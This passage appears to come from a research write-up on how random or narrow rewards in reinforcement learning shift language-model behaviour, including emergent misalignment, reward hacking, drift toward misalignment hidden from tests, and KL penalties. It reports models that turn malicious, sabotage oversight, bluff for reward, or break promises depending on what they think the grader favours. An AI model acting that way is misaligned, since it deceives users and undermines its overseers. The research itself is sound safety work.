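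A simpler possible explanation is that the model already wrote about income before training and nothing in training made it stop. Measuring how often these remarks appear throughout training would help distinguish the two explanations. If early rewards reinforced the remarks, they should become more common at first and then level off once the model decides by nationality alone.

### Spillover from narrow rewards

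Rewarding one behaviour can change others, even on prompts that never appear in training. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model only on buggy programs, with a higher average reward for exposing a bug than for calling the program correct. The model recognised 80% of correct programs before training, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case. The reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit still spread to responses outside this personality, and OpenAI thinks this was partly because it reused model-written text in supervised fine-tuning.

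More worrying changes can follow when the rewarded behaviour suggests a bad character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first found this effect when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also became malicious in unrelated conversations.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that reinforcement learning on a narrow task can also make a model misbehave outside that task. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini in separate runs on code, health, law and car maintenance, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They then asked the models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

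Misalignment increased as training went on and was substantially greater in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In similar experiments with supervised fine-tuning, safety training made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses.

Some of the misaligned models mentioned a "bad boy" persona or similar characters in their reasoning. This fits the idea that the model generalises from the role that seems to earn the reward. A numerical reward is too simple to describe a villain, so Wang and colleagues think training draws on a character the model already represents.

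In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model was rewarded for its own payoff over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one in which a player decides how to share money with someone else.

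All these rewards carried learnable signal, since they consistently favoured bug reports, goblins, wrong answers or defection. The results are evidence that learning what a reward favours can also change behaviour the reward doesn't check, but they don't show how training on noise affects a model's character.

Spillover also has limits. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise reports a model that learned to exploit its rewards without becoming generally malicious. This may be because cheating on a coding test suggests a less sinister role than giving someone dangerous medical advice does.

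### Does undirected drift lead to misalignment?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the idea that an aligned model will eventually become misaligned if developers modify it enough times. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot, which random motion spreads out because few arrangements of molecules keep it inside. If few settings of a model's parameters make it aligned, random changes should likewise tend to make it less aligned.

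Developers can test for misalignment and correct it, but this may only select for misalignment that their tests miss. If so, hidden misalignment would build up even under regular testing.

The mathematics of random updates partly supports the first step. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. If noise raises the log-odds of refusal by 3 in half of the runs and lowers them by 3 in the other half, the average refusal rate falls to about 92%, because the rate has far more room to fall than to rise. But random rewards on such requests would produce little noise, since nearly all the rollouts would be refusals, so most of the noise would have to come from training on other prompts.

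Clymer and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. A model that is misaligned, capable and able to hide its misalignment is also in a very specific state, so it is not obvious why random changes would lead there. The argument holds only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, which nobody has tested. A commenter on their post adds that damage to fine-tuning should mostly return a model to the behaviour of its base model, which might be incoherent but wouldn't have coherent bad goals. The clearest failures under random reward fit the commenter's view better than they fit secret misalignment, since those models lost abilities such as maths.

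Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that could drift out of alignment at different rates, and removed the misaligned ones they detected. This left mostly slow-drifting agents, so alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps. The decline was much faster when few of the original agents drifted slowly.

Their small experiment on real models was inconclusive. Further fine-tuning hardly changed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but leave it open for more capable ones.

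### What a KL penalty restrains

A KL penalty limits drift whatever its cause. Clay and colleagues write the penalised objective as

$$U(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and a larger c gives the penalty more weight. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/c}.$$

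Under random reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes that model the best policy. Noise still moves the model during training, but the penalty pulls it back, so separate runs should stop drifting further apart.

With ground-truth reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, so the mix of styles among correct responses stays the same. In the earlier example, compliments appeared in 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, or 55% overall. Even if the model always answered correctly, the ideal penalised policy would use compliments in only 60% of its answers. Without a penalty, the reward would not stop that share from reaching 100%.

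The penalty measures how much the model changes, regardless of how important the change is, and usually covers only the training prompts. If a model went from refusing a dangerous request 99% of the time to complying 99% of the time, the divergence on that prompt would be about 4.5. If such requests made up one in 1,000 training prompts, they would add only 0.0045 to the average. If training included none of them, the change would not affect the penalty.

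Chen and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their random-reward runs, as Shao and colleagues did, so their results show drift without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to the starting model even without that penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning favours those that diverge little from the starting model, and that models forget less when this divergence is small. But their finding concerns tasks that have a solution, and a random reward gives the model no task to solve.

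### Honesty, refusals and flattery under random reward

No published study appears to have measured honesty, refusals or flattery before and after training on purely random rewards. Clay and colleagues tested their random-reward models on maths, general knowledge and instruction following.

The lottery runs provide the closest evidence about honesty. A model could bluff by claiming that a statement followed from the facts when it did not, and bluffing always earned a fixed reward. When the lottery's average reward was lower than this, all nine runs collapsed into bluffing. In the matching runs with a checker, five of nine models ended mostly honest. These five also bluffed more at first, but recovered as their lists improved and earned more reward. However, the lottery was random only with respect to the quality of the list. Bluffing still consistently earned more, so noise did not cause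 the collapse.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) chose 20 values at random and trained models with rewards that either emphasised or suppressed each one. Emphasising "self-expression" led to more flattery, in the form of inappropriate agreement with users, than suppressing it did. "Clinical precision" had the opposite effect. These rewards were informative, even though the values were chosen at random.

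A direct experiment would start with a chat model that already has safety training and train it with coin-flip rewards, using maths prompts in one set of runs and ordinary conversations in another. Each set would need about 32 seeds, with and without a KL penalty. Before and after training, researchers would measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, drops a correct answer when the user disagrees, and admits failing a task. They would also test its general ability, so that they don't mistake a loss of ability for dishonesty.

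The spread between runs would matter as much as the average. A pure random walk could make some models more flattering and others less while barely changing the average, whereas amplification would move most runs in the same direction. Comparing the spread with the variation between repeated tests of a single model would show how much of the spread came from training. If the runs' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 32 runs would have a standard error of about 0.9 points.

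The honesty tests should also contain no signs that honesty is rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models related to OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.
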